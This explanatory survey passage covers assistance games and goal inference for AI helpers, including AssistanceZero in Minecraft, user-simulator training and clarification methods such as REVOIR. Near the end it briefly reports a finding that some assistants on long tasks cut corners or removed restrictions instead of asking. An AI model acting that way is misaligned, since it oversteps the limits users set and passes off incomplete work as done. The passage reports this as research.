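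Another shortcut is to consider only a few complete goals at a time. In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to propose goals that a person doing chores in a simulated home might have. Their program predicts what someone with each goal would do next and discards the goals whose predictions turn out wrong. When none are left, it gets new ones from the network. The robot then looks for subgoals that many of the proposed goals share. If the person has picked up two forks but could be setting either of two tables, the robot hands them two plates instead of guessing which table to put them on. This worked better than the methods they compared it with, but the robot can't infer a goal that the network never proposes.

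### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human sees the blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. Each possible house is a goal, and there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ of them, far too many to list. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each containing one of ten block types, including air. The human and the assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Each has over 20,000 possible actions, although few are valid at any given moment. A game lasts up to 1,500 steps. A correct placement or removal scores 1, and an incorrect one loses 1.

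The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning method that makes actions more likely if they have led to high rewards. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed or broke were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after the researchers modified the rewards and the training, the assistant built only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero, the method they developed instead, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

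- the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house;
- the probability of each action the human might take next;
- a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- an estimate of the future reward.

The goal prediction has 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities, one for each position and block type. Like the twenty probabilities for the meal, these leave out links between features. This makes the estimate of immediate reward only slightly less accurate, because the game scores each block separately. If there is a 70% chance that a stone belongs in an empty position and a 30% chance that the position should stay empty, placing a stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, whatever the rest of the house looks like. The network can still learn how blocks are related, since each prediction depends on the whole history.

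To choose an action, the assistant simulates possible futures with a tree search based on AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go. AlphaZero knows the rules of its games, but here the next state depends on the human and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint. Each simulation therefore uses the network's predictions:

1. Choose an assistant action that looks valuable or that the search has rarely tried.
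2. Draw a human action from the predicted probabilities.
3. Work out the new state and the expected reward. The human's action is evidence about the goal, so the search scores that action with the goal prediction it makes afterwards.
4. Continue until the simulation reaches a history that is new to the search, then use the network's estimate for the remaining reward.

The search adds each simulated human action to the simulated history, so its prediction of the person's goal changes as the simulation proceeds. Unlike QMDP, it can therefore include the information an action would reveal when it calculates that action's value.

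During training, the network learns to choose the actions that the search prefers and to predict later rewards, the human's actions and the true blueprint. In a smaller test, an assistant without the network's memory of the game contributed nothing, while the full version built 25% of the house. Turning off the search after training did not change the results, so the search helped by improving the network during training.

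### Finding a realistic human to train with

AssistanceZero needs a simulated human to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people, half of them with help from an experienced player. They compared several kinds of simulated human with real people:

| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
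| Maximizes reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and searches ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximizing models built much faster than people and predicted human actions badly. The imitation model predicted actions best, but its small errors accumulated, so it built too slowly. A combined model searched for rewarding actions while favouring those that people were likely to take. Assistants trained with the combined model also did best when paired with other simulated humans, and those trained with reward-maximizing models did worst.

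The combined model plans as though the assistant will do nothing, so it doesn't choose actions to teach the assistant. The imitation part may still have learned some teaching behavior from the recordings.

### Results with simulated and real people

The researchers compared AssistanceZero with two other ways of training an assistant. The first learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions without the blueprint, much as a program that completes code learns from existing code. The second started from that network and then learned to imitate the experienced player. With the combined human model, the results on new houses were:

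| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero reduced the human's work by 27%. The imitation method learned from only nine sessions of expert help, so it might do better with more data.

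Sixteen real people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They weren't told which assistant they had. They rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation assistant at 1.7 and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it responded to corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the rest itself.

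AssistanceZero relies on three of the assumptions that make assistance games easier. Both partners see the whole world and each other's actions, the blueprint never changes, and the assistant trains against a fixed model of the human, so its problem is a POMDP. The participants also knew exactly what to build, and anyone could remove a wrong block with one action.

AssistanceZero gives up guarantees in order to handle so many goals. No one has proved that its predictions are accurate or that its policy is close to the best response, even to the simulated human it trained with. The best possible score in this game is also unknown, so we can't tell how close the 26% is to it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say AssistanceZero performs well empirically, but their own guarantees cover only repeated single exchanges.

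The assistant also plans less far ahead than the game's full 1,500 steps. It was trained with a discount factor of 0.95 per step, so a reward 90 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value. This short horizon works for building because each correct block earns a reward immediately.

### Assistants that use language

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models, the systems behind chatbots, in the same way. The actions would be messages, and the hidden goal would be a description of a task. One language model would simulate the human, and another, given the task description, would judge the result. For a programming assistant, the goal could be a set of tests the code must pass. Training on whole conversations would give the assistant an incentive to ask questions, since a better answer later could make up for the delay.

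*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses a similar setup for training. A simulated user has an intent taken from a real conversation, and the assistant sees only what the user writes. Conversations last up to five turns, a limit that covers 91% of the source conversations. The simulated user determines how the conversation continues, so an assistant that does well with a poor simulation may do badly with real people.

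Other methods plan during the conversation instead of training a new model. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets the set of goals grow and shrink as the person talks. Someone who asks for cake ingredients may later add that the cake is for twelve people and must not contain dairy. A language model proposes sets of goals, compares them in pairs and drops the unlikely ones.

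A test with 30 multiple-choice questions shows where this method can fail. When the list of candidates included the right answer, pairwise comparison always found it, while asking the model directly for the most likely candidate worked about 60% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right only 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods. On shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of the method matched or beat simpler assistants, mostly as judged by language models. Ma and colleagues make "no claims of optimality or convergence".

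*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the POMDP version of an assistance game to the choice between asking and acting. In question-answering tests, the paper's assistant, REVOIR, keeps five weighted guesses about what the user wants. It simulates how a user with each intent would answer a question, updates the weights and estimates how good its next action would then be. It asks only if the expected improvement in that action outweighs the penalty for asking.

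With only five guesses, the assistant can easily miss the exact goal. If a goal has a probability of 10%, five independent guesses miss it 59% of the time. But a near miss may still be good enough, because an answer or a meal can satisfy part of what someone wants.

In a simulated household, REVOIR had to cook for users with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Tracking the preferences separately helped substantially. In the question-answering tests, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers, because a correction also reveals the goal. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions, and generally even fewer when given more computation. These tests used smaller models such as GPT-5.4-mini, so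 the strongest current models may behave differently.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that if the assistant considers enough possible actions, asking a question can't lower its expected reward, not counting the penalty for asking. But that expectation comes from the assistant's own beliefs, which may be wrong. All the users were simulated, although human annotators agreed in 72 of 89 cases with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer.

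*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) does not infer goals. Its coding assistant writes only the predictable part of what comes next and leaves the decisions to the human. Suppose the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, and the assistant writes only while their combined probability stays above 0.7. The first three have a combined probability of 0.81, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.41, so the assistant writes only three. This removes the need for a list of goals, but Puig and colleagues argue that helping in a home without knowing the person's goal would often be counterproductive.

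### When the goal becomes clear only late

Long tasks are especially difficult if the assistant has to take irreversible actions before it knows the goal. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that takes 30 actions on a quarterly report before realizing that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. An early question might have prevented this, but it might have been unnecessary if the answer was in a file the assistant was about to read.

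Suppose the two meanings are equally likely, a question is as much trouble as two actions, and a wrong guess wastes 30 actions. Guessing immediately wastes 15 actions on average, so asking is better. If the assistant has to read the files anyway, and reading them reduces the chance of error to 5%, the expected waste falls to 1.5 actions and it no longer needs to ask. But if it will also send the report to investors, and sending the wrong one is as bad as 500 wasted actions, the expected loss is at least 25 actions. In that case, the assistant should read the files first and ask before sending the report.

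Planning only one question ahead, as REVOIR does, can fail when the assistant needs several answers. Suppose there are four equally likely dishes that differ in two features. Making the right dish is worth 1, making a wrong one is worth 0, and leaving the cooking to the human is worth 0.6. Each question reveals one feature and reduces the total by 0.1. After one answer, the assistant would still have only a 50% chance of making the right dish, so it would leave the cooking to the human. An assistant that plans one question ahead therefore asks nothing and gets 0.6, although it would get 0.8 by asking both questions.

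Discounting can similarly hide late consequences. With a discount factor of 0.95, a loss of 100 that comes 90 steps after the action causing it counts for only about 1 when the assistant chooses that action. A designer could instead subtract the loss when the assistant takes the irreversible action, but only if they can recognize such actions in advance.

*LHAW* (2026), which tests current assistants on long tasks with incomplete instructions, concludes that they lack reliable ways to recognize missing information and to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption. Some cut corners or removed restrictions instead of asking. REVOIR asked all its household questions before it started cooking, which protects the early steps but doesn't help with questions that arise halfway through.
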